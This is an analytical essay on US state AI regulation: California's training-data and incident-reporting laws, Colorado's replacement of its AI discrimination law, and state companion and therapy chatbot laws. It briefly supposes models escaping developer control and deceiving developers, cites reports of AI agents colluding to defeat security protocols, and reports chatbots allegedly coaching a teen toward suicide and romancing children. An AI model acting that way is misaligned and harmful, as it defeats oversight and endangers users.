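Another California law, AB 2013, is a better test of whether the state can make developers disclose what they would rather keep private. The law, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to systems of any size that are available to Californians and were released since January 2022. Unlike the safety frameworks, these disclosures went against recent industry practice, since most leading developers had stopped describing their training data in any detail.

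xAI sued in federal court on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, so compulsory publication would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague and compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 the judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

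The law applied to xAI because it had users in California, even though it was chartered in Nevada and had data centers in Memphis. To avoid the disclosure, xAI had to win in court or stop serving Californians.

AB 2013 has probably had less effect than its supporters hoped. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with fairly general descriptions of their training data. Anyone in the country can read these, but an author couldn't use them to find out whether a particular book was included. The European Union has required a public summary of training data for new models since August 2025, so developers that sell there would have had to publish something anyway.

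### A useful minimum, or three versions of one form

The laws give the public and officials protections and information that voluntary frameworks did not. Companies can now face penalties for misleading people about their safety practices. Safety staff who report a serious danger have legal protection in California and will soon have it in Illinois. States will also receive confidential information about models that companies use internally, which outsiders rarely see. These gains require only that the public record be more reliable than before, even if California's legislators did not choose the ideal standard.

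But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow in all three states. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the incident as a theft only if it led to death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage to another company's computers, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law Newsom signed may therefore not cover some of the incidents that worried him. His September order refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

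The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. For much bigger developers, the risk of bad publicity or a shareholder suit probably matters more.

The complaint that these laws duplicate one another is also fair. From 2027, a developer with a serious incident will have to give almost the same information to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It will also send summaries of internal risks to all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an emerging patchwork. For now, the extra paperwork is minor for a company with over $500 million in revenue. It could become more serious if New York's office adds requirements by regulation, or if the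 three states' attorneys general interpret the same sentence differently.

### Enforcement in the first year

Only California's law was in force during 2026, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty under it. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act independently over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

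The dispute shows a problem with letting companies write the standard they must follow. A developer has good reason to make vague promises because precise ones are easier to break. The attorney general can compare the company's conduct with its framework, but may find it hard to prove a violation if the text can be read two ways. Illinois's auditors could help by finding these ambiguities before a release, but they do not start until 2028.

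In January 2027, California is due to publish its first anonymized summary of the incidents developers have reported. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026, that Newsom was already planning an executive order to help agencies put new AI safety rules into effect faster, including laws the legislature had not yet passed.

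## Colorado's law on AI in high-stakes decisions and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. In May 2026, before that law had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that imposes fewer duties. Of all the episodes in state AI law, this one looks most like a race to the bottom. Frontier-model laws, by contrast, mostly gained duties as they spread from California to New York and Illinois.

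### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or essential government services. The law applied to developers, which build such systems, and deployers, which use them, if they did business in Colorado. It protected only Colorado residents.

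The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Including impact made the duty much broader, because software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment may reject more women than men.

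Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, and describe their systems on a public website. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip these steps if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for the assessments, and to warn the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

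Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company that followed the law's procedures was presumed to have used reasonable care, so most companies could have met the duty of care largely by doing the paperwork. But the attorney general could still try to prove that a company had been careless.

### One loan application under both laws

Suppose a finance company with 400 employees makes car loans online, using scoring software from a developer in Texas. An applicant in Pueblo, Colorado, asks to borrow $15,000. The software scores the applicant at 580, and the company rejects anyone below 600. The score is low partly because the software counted someone else's missed payment. Among all its Colorado applicants, the company approves 64% of white applicants and 48% of Latino applicants.

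The 2024 law would have required the company to look for that gap before anyone complained. The gap might be lawful, since it could reflect differences in income or debt that a lender may consider. But the company would still have had to analyze the risk of discrimination and record what it did to reduce that risk. If it found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

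The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require the company to look for the gap. Existing discrimination law still applies, and if someone sues under Colorado's own discrimination law, the court divides fault between the lender and the software's developer. But a rejected applicant has no way of knowing how other applicants fared.

The applicant keeps most of the individual rights in the 2024 law. The company must give notice that it uses the software, and a prominent notice on the application website is enough (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must describe the software's role and explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can have the mistaken payment corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

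| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing law applies |
| Risk program and yearly assessments | Required, except for some small deployers | Not required |
| After a rejection | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the data used | The AI's role, with details of the data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
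| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem, until 2030 |

The replacement is stricter about what counts as human review. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and cannot simply defer to the software. In the example, considering the evidence should mean looking at the payment record. But a company may be able to refuse a review by showing it would cost too much.

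Federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so borrowers lose little from the change in what companies must explain. The replacement lets lenders put the information Colorado requires in the same notice. Job applicants could lose more, because federal law gives them no general right to know why an employer rejected them. The 2024 law would have entitled them to the main reasons whenever AI was a substantial factor. The replacement's text requires only a description of the decision and of the software's part in it, though the attorney general's rules could require more.

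Colorado's replacement law seems better described as a retreat than a refinement, because it removes the duty to check for discrimination, which was the center of the 2024 law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is partly right, since the replacement keeps the rights a rejected person would use and covers people the 2024 law left out, such as a Kansan who applies for a job in Denver.

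### How the law came apart

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on May 17, 2024, he told legislators that he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. He objected that the law regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone meant to discriminate, and he worried about a patchwork of state laws. The following month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it.

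Rodriguez introduced a rewrite of the law in late April 2025, with little of the legislative session left. On May 5 he asked a committee to kill it because business and consumer groups had not agreed on the terms. That day, Polis and Weiser signed a letter with Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, and others asking legislators to delay the law until January 2027, according to Rocky Mountain Voice.

Legislators tried again in a special session that August, but a tentative deal failed over how much developers should pay when a deployer's use of their software discriminates. They agreed only to delay the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

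Polis then convened a group of business and consumer representatives, which published an outline of a replacement in March 2026. Rodriguez introduced the bill on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

The compromise settled how developers and deployers share liability, the question that had sunk the August deal. In a discrimination suit, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the developer's software as intended, and each company's share depends on its own fault. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the replacement also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's liability for discrimination. A large software company therefore cannot use its standard contract to pass that cost to a small employer. Much of the two-year argument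 had been between businesses that build AI and businesses that buy it, and neither side could end it by leaving Colorado.

### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the 2024 law. It argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also claimed that the law regulated business outside Colorado, denied equal protection, and was too vague.

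The speech argument was weaker because the 2024 law mostly exempted chatbots whose usage policies barred discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in a high-stakes decision. Colorado was therefore regulating xAI's chatbot, Grok, mainly as a tool for choosing tenants or employees, and states have long regulated how companies make those choices. xAI could reply that a developer trains one model for every use, so a duty that applies to loan decisions might change the model's answers for all users.

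xAI's complaint said the law failed to define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination", according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The law actually defined the first at length, though broadly. It did not define the second, which appeared in an exception for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

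The Justice Department also challenged that exception when it moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between races or sexes while allowing some discrimination that advanced diversity. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado could have answered that widening a pool affects who gets considered rather than who gets chosen. American employment law has also restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971. But the Supreme Court has become more skeptical of race-conscious policies, so the department's argument was not frivolous.

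Nobody has had to answer these arguments in court yet. On the day the Justice Department intervened, all three parties asked the judge to pause the case. Weiser said in their motion, quoted by StateScoop, that he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27, goes further and bars him from acting on any violation that occurs before a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after it.

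The order also covers the replacement. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to make its request. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, he published drafts on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. He must finish by January 1, 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was still open and the enforcement pause still in place in early October. If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI can wait until January 28 to file. The replacement will take effect on January 1, but unless the order changes, Weiser will never be able to penalize companies under it for violations in the first weeks.

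xAI may find the replacement harder to attack. The duty to prevent discrimination is gone, along with the exception for diversity. A general chatbot falls outside the law if its developer does not market it for high-stakes decisions and its usage policy forbids them.

### Why Colorado gave way

Colorado's technology companies warned that the 2024 law would drive business away, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state. Threatening to stop selling in Colorado made more sense than threatening to move a headquarters, since moving would not have exempted a company that still did business there. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, so a startup with $10 million in national revenue might earn about $175,000 there. If compliance cost more than that, the startup would do better to leave the Colorado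 market. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose nearly $9 million by leaving, so the same threat was less credible from a large developer.

There is little evidence that companies left Colorado because of the law. Palantir moved from Denver to Miami but did not cite it. No company seems to have publicly withdrawn a product because of the law, but it never took effect, so companies had little reason to. The fear of losing business probably still influenced legislators, who had to decide before anyone could find out whether it was justified.

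The law's cost and vagueness explain its replacement better than competition between states does. The law counted a system as a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome, which might include software that only sorted résumés. Landlords, hospitals and school districts would have had to assess software they had not built and could not inspect. Denver's mayor signed the letter asking for a delay, even though a city cannot relocate to avoid a state law. The replacement removed the duties that businesses had called most burdensome and kept the cheaper ones.

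Consumer groups countered that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know software helped make it, and that companies exaggerated the burden to weaken a law that already favored them. Consumer Reports, which supported the 2024 law, wanted it stricter and objected to how much companies could withhold as trade secrets. These groups were right that the law was milder than its critics often implied, since individuals could not sue under it and companies could qualify for a presumption that they had used reasonable care. But a small employer would still have had to pay someone to work out whether the law covered it.

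Colorado's retreat began before the federal pressure. Polis asked for changes in May 2024, and legislators delayed the law in August 2025. President Trump's executive order, which criticized Colorado's law by name, followed in December. The business and consumer representatives had also agreed on their outline before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have helped the bill pass in twelve days, although Weiser's promise not to enforce the old law had removed some of the urgency. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the old law, even though the state had already repealed it.

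No other state had enacted the same law as Colorado by the end of the 2025 sessions, which made the cost problem worse. Legislators from many states had worked together on similar bills, so supporters had reason to expect that others would soon follow. If they had, companies could have spread the cost of one risk program over several states, and leaving all of those states would have cost much more than leaving Colorado alone.

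### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia came closest to adopting a law like Colorado's. In February 2025 its legislature narrowly passed a bill with the same basic design that applied to fewer systems, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24. He argued that it would burden startups without large compliance departments and harm job creation and investment in Virginia. This is the clearest case in which a governor rejected a Colorado-style law partly to keep a state attractive to business. But Youngkin also thought the state's existing laws on discrimination and privacy were adequate, so he might have vetoed the bill even if Virginia weren't competing with other states for business.

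In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a bill in December 2024 that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower one, which became law that June. The Texas act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and says that unequal effects alone do not prove intent. The finance company's gap between 64% and 48% would not by itself show a violation. Capriglione filed the narrower bill ten days before Youngkin's veto and months before Colorado first delayed its law, so he was not matching a concession by either state.

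Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. In 2024 Lamont said he was not convinced that each state should act alone or that Connecticut should go first, which is different from wanting to undercut Colorado. Connecticut later enacted an AI law, the CART Act, whose first duties began on October 1, 2026. Mills reports that employers giving the official notice required before mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI played a part.

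### States that tightened the rules for employers

Illinois took a simpler approach to AI in employment. In August 2024, less than three months after Colorado passed its law, it amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI. Since January 2026, an employer there has had to tell workers and applicants when it uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing. It may not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

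The Illinois law is stricter than Colorado's 2024 law in one respect. A worker in Illinois can file a complaint with a state agency and later go to court, while in Colorado only the attorney general could have enforced the law. But Illinois does not require a risk program or yearly assessment, and it added AI to a law that employers and judges already knew. The change drew much less opposition and took effect on time. If employers' threats to leave were enough to defeat strict rules on AI discrimination, the Illinois law should have run into trouble too.

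California has also tightened its rules, mostly through agencies. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated tools, and require employers to keep related records for four years. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many companies to notify workers or consumers, and often let them opt out, before using automated technology for major decisions about them.

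In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a California bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. He called it too broad. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, brought the idea back in 2026 as SB 947. The agencies' rules do not depend on that bill.

New York City shows why passing a rule may not be enough. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used a covered tool, but the researchers could not tell, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply.

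Colorado's replacement law has a similar weakness because it applies only when software "materially influences" a decision. Weiser's draft rules set detailed standards for material influence and human review, according to Byte Back. Companies might still interpret those standards in their own favor, and enforcement will be limited. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would require two-fifths of one employee's time.

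### A race to the bottom or one failed design?

Competition for business had some influence on these decisions. Youngkin cited investment in his veto, and Colorado's legislators heard many warnings that companies would avoid the state. But there is little evidence that states weakened their rules in response to one another. Colorado was not trying to match Texas, and it would have gained few companies by doing so. Its legislators passed a new chatbot safety law in the same month that they replaced the AI discrimination law. Meanwhile, Illinois and California were adding rules for employers.

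The record better fits the failure of one law's design than a race to the bottom. Frontier-model laws apply mainly to a few large developers, most of which were already doing much of the required work. Colorado's 2024 law required assessments from thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which had bought their software from other companies. States that imposed simpler duties, or built on existing discrimination law, have had less trouble keeping those duties in place.

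Colorado may still influence other states. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the state's draft rules to shape AI policy elsewhere because they cover data that California's privacy rules exempt. Lenders in particular will have to pay attention to them. Legislatures that want a tested text can also copy Colorado's replacement law, which passed almost unanimously.

The duties Colorado kept will probably do less for people outside the state than the ones it dropped. A lender knows where each applicant lives, so it can easily limit notices and human review to Coloradans. The benefits of an impact assessment would have been harder to limit to one state. If the finance company had found that its software wrongly rejected Latino applicants in Pueblo, it would have had good reason to fix the same software for applicants in Kansas.

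## Companion and therapy chatbots, and whether firms split products by state

Like lenders, chatbot companies can change or block a service in a single state, although they often do not know their users' addresses and have to estimate location from an internet connection. Many chatbot laws also concern features that a company can switch on and off, so chatbots are a good test of whether companies will split AI products by state. So far the largest companies have mostly added protections for minors nationwide, while at least one therapy app has blocked users in Illinois.

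### What the main laws require

Companion chatbots hold humanlike conversations over weeks or months, and some users come to treat them as friends or romantic partners. New York and California passed the first laws on these chatbots in 2025. Utah and Illinois passed laws on mental health chatbots the same year.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental-health chatbots (2025) | Tell users they are talking to AI, and do not sell their messages or health information | State agency, up to $2,500 per violation |
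| Illinois, AI therapy (2025) | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | State agency, up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, companions (2025) | Tell users it is AI at the start and every three hours, and refer suicidal users to crisis services | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Crisis referrals for everyone, with break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Lawsuits by injured users |
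| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Age checks, time limits, risk assessments and audits to protect minors | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by harmed children or their parents |
| New York, minors (2026) | Age checks, and a ban on 12 kinds of unsafe feature for minors | Attorney general |

The penalty for New York's first law comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The penalties for Utah and Illinois come from Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by the app maker Veisund. Utah permits mental-health chatbots and gives companies that file a safety policy a legal defense, while Illinois prohibits the service unless a professional provides it.

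California's SB 1119 covers anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state", according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Most of its duties start in July 2027. A company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a minor can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change those limits. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering minors excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or claiming to be conscious. Companies that bar minors are exempt from most of these duties but must still check ages.

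Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans many of the same things. Companies will have to offer several ways of checking age, including one that needs no government ID, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the banned categories are broadly worded or undefined. But the two states' rules mostly seem to add to each other rather than conflict, so companies could probably satisfy both with a single version for minors.

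### How the laws spread

Ten more states passed their first companion-chatbot laws in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of these ten states, New York and California. Republicans lead four of the ten (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Brennen's count for the first half of the year was higher because it included laws on similar products.

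Most chatbot bills did not pass. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted about 126 bills in 37 states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a Republican's bill.

All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, the two main duties in New York's original law. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Idaho followed Nebraska's text closely. But several states went further than New York and California had in 2025. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require hourly reminders for minors instead of one every three hours, according to Gluck and Fryc. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this where a chatbot might produce sexual material.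 Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, which the states that copied Virginia's privacy law refused to do.

Connecticut also forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Newsom vetoed a California bill with a similar test, AB 1064 (described by Tech Policy Press), in October 2025, writing that the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) linked the veto to companies' threats to leave California. Leaving would not have freed a company from the bill, so the threat could have influenced Newsom only by putting jobs and investment at risk. If it did, the effect did not last, since he signed SB 1119 eleven months later.

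Companies have influenced the wording of these laws, as Amazon did with Virginia's privacy law. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has helped write state chatbot laws while pushing for loopholes. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similarly worded bills that would let a company treat users as adults until they gave their age, even if they were probably minors. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects that companies cannot verify age without invading privacy. California's SB 1119 closes the loophole but somewhat reduces privacy, because a company has to find out which users are children unless it restricts everyone.

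Colorado's attorney general has drafted rules on what counts as "reasonable measures" to protect minors, a phrase that appears in several states' statutes. Tobey and colleagues write that regulators and courts in other states could use the final rules to interpret similar laws, since no other state with a companion chatbot law has comparable guidance.

Illinois's therapy law has mostly spread to smaller states. Moen reports that Rhode Island copied its structure almost word for word in June 2026 and that Vermont passed its own version that month. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Tennessee, but Tennessee's law only bars companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. California's legislature passed a bill with the same title as Illinois's by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according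 to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### How therapy apps responded to Illinois

Ash, an app marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped letting people in Illinois set up profiles in August 2025. The company told them in a notice that the state was "figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that by October the company was using the app to urge them to email their legislators, and to complain that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots free to cause harm. State law plainly caused this withdrawal, since the company gave it as the reason and blocked new profiles only in the state that had passed it.

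The website of another app, Earkick, changed its description of the app from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday. Illinois's law does not ban wellness apps such as Calm, so an app maker has good reason to describe its product as one. If the law prompted Earkick's change, it altered what people in every state saw. But by then Nevada had also banned AI from presenting itself as a therapist, and AI therapy was attracting criticism nationally, so the timing does not show that Illinois's law was the cause. A new description may not be enough to comply with that law if the chatbot still does a therapist's work.

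ChatGPT stayed available in Illinois. Many people use it for therapy, though OpenAI doesn't market it for that, and AEI notes that the law gives little guidance on such services. Some people who lost access to Ash may have turned to ChatGPT instead, much as stricter car standards lead some drivers to keep their old cars. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switched to ChatGPT.

Market size helps explain why an app would leave a state. Moen reads the laws of Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont as prohibiting AI therapy without a licensed professional. Those four states have about 5% of the country's population. If Newsom had signed California's bill, the figure would have been about 17%. An app maker facing the loss of a sixth of its market would have had much more reason to hire licensed therapists to run the service.

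### Why the largest companies changed their rules for minors

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI announced parental controls within days, and in mid-September it said it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that the parental controls followed the lawsuit and were possibly an attempt to ward off federal regulation. State chatbot laws did not compel either change, because California had not yet enacted SB 243 and New York's law required neither feature.

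State officials may still have influenced OpenAI in other ways. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about children's safety while deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, protected children who used their chatbots.

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens. Users are automatically placed in it if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17, according to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, mentions no limit by state. The launch came as California's legislature was finishing SB 1119, so the bill could have affected the product. OpenAI may also have supported the bill because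 it was close to what the company already planned.

OpenAI's position on regulation changed. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that the company's lobbyists opposed a similar bill in 2025, before it agreed with Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, to support a joint ballot measure. As with California's privacy law, the prospect of an initiative gave a company reason to negotiate. SB 1119 also became easier for AI companies to accept. Shortly before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Gizmodo, though it is unclear whether OpenAI was involved.

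Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, made a more drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by late November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, and several families had already sued it over harm to their children. Newsom had signed SB 243 sixteen days earlier. But that law required break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors, and Character.AI could have met those requirements without withdrawing its main product from them.

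After Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, Meta retrained them to avoid such conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps while it built a new version. By then, a senator had opened an investigation, and New Mexico was about to take Meta to trial over child safety on its platforms.

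Lawsuits, bad publicity and federal inquiries explain the first round of nationwide changes better than chatbot statutes do, because the companies acted before the statutes required it and went beyond what they required. But the pressures overlapped so closely in late 2025 that nobody can say how much each contributed. Chatbot laws may also have mattered by leading companies to expect stricter ones.

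### What it costs to treat states differently

A company can estimate where a user is by looking up their internet address in a commercial database. These databases identify countries more reliably than states, because an internet provider may route traffic through another state. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025, it also cut off some people outside the state whose phone companies routed their traffic through servers in Mississippi. Online sportsbooks, which may take bets only in certain states, locate users more accurately by checking a phone's GPS and nearby Wi-Fi networks. A chatbot company could do the same, but it would have to ask people for their precise location before they discussed their mental health.

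If a therapy app has a million users, including 37,000 in Illinois, and its location check misses 2% of the Illinois users, the company would still be serving 740 people there. The maximum penalty would be $7.4 million if the state treated each of those users as a separate violation. A regulator would probably be lenient with a company that had made a real effort to block users in the state, but a small app maker could not be sure of that.

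Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else, so someone in Chicago can appear to be in Indiana. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, raised this objection to a Minnesota bill that would have banned minors from using chatbots for recreation, and added that some minors would use their parents' information. A teenager in Illinois can use a VPN to escape a block on Illinois users, but appearing to be in another state doesn't help if the company applies its age checks and teen settings nationwide.

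A company has to test each set of safety settings separately. If it kept one version for adults and another for minors in each of the 12 states with companion laws, plus two for the rest of the country, it would have 26 to maintain. In practice it could combine many of these, and switching on a reminder in Georgia takes little work. But rules on flattery or emotional dependence affect how the chatbot answers in thousands of conversations. The company would have to check that its instructions for one state worked and did not, for example, make the chatbot cold toward a child asking for help.

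Lawsuits make splitting riskier still. If a company protected teenagers in California but not in Ohio, it could expect lawyers for a bereaved Ohio family to ask why. In many states, a plaintiff can argue that a product is defective because a safer design was practical, and the Californian version would be strong evidence of that. Such a claim does not require a chatbot statute. Levy reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection law. In March, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) raised the possibility that court rulings would set de facto standards before legislators did.

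### Websites that blocked whole states

Some websites have blocked a state rather than comply with its law. Since 2023 about half the states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, usually through an ID or a similar check. Pornhub blocked Utah in May 2023 and had blocked more than 15 states by 2025. It stayed in Louisiana, where residents could prove their age with a state digital ID, but its parent company said traffic there fell by about 80%. If most visitors will leave rather than identify themselves, a site loses little more by blocking the state.

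Some people still found pornography despite the blocks. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with and without these laws. After a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Searches only roughly measure what people watched, but they suggest that many visitors moved to sites that ignored the law.

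Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi because the state's law would have required it to check every user's age and get parents' consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It said a small company could not manage this. A month later, it agreed to comply with narrower age-check laws in South Dakota and Wyoming and kept operating there. All three states are small markets, so the different responses probably had more to do with what each law required than with how many users Bluesky would have lost.

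### Which chatbot rules are likely to spread

Companies have little reason to confine a warning label to one state, even if they could do so easily, as in the earlier model of the firm's choice, because showing the label elsewhere costs almost nothing. Splitting a product by state saves money only if applying the rule in the other states would cost more than telling users apart.

Suppose eight million American minors use a chatbot, one million of them in California, and treating California separately costs the company $1 million a year. A reminder that the chatbot is AI might cost the company one cent a year per minor by reducing use. Extending the reminder to the other seven million would cost $70,000, so the company should show it to everyone. A two-hour daily limit might cost $2 per minor, or $14 million outside California. Applying the limit only in California would save the company $13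 million a year, so it would do that unless it expected to lose more than that from lawsuits or lost trust over the difference. These numbers are illustrative, since companies do not publish what such features cost them.

By this reasoning, disclosures and crisis referrals should spread most easily. Safety tests and audits should too, for the same reasons as in the frontier-model laws. Time limits are much more likely to stay in California. In its letter supporting SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) describes break reminders and "Quiet Hours" for teenagers but no daily cap. It also calls the chatbot's memory of past conversations integral to the product for teenagers, while the law turns that memory off by default for children under 16. OpenAI must decide by July 2027 whether to give teenagers in other states California's defaults.

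How a company responds to a ban depends on how much of its business the ban removes. Tennessee bans presenting AI as a mental health professional, a sales pitch that a company can drop nationwide. Illinois's ban covers a therapy app's whole product, so following it everywhere would mean closing down, and leaving Illinois costs far less. Companies that serve the general public can instead stop serving minors and stay in every state. Character.AI did this before any state required it, and SB 1119 makes it more attractive because companies that exclude children are exempt from most of the bill's duties. Connecticut's foreseeability test could have the same effect, at least within Connecticut.

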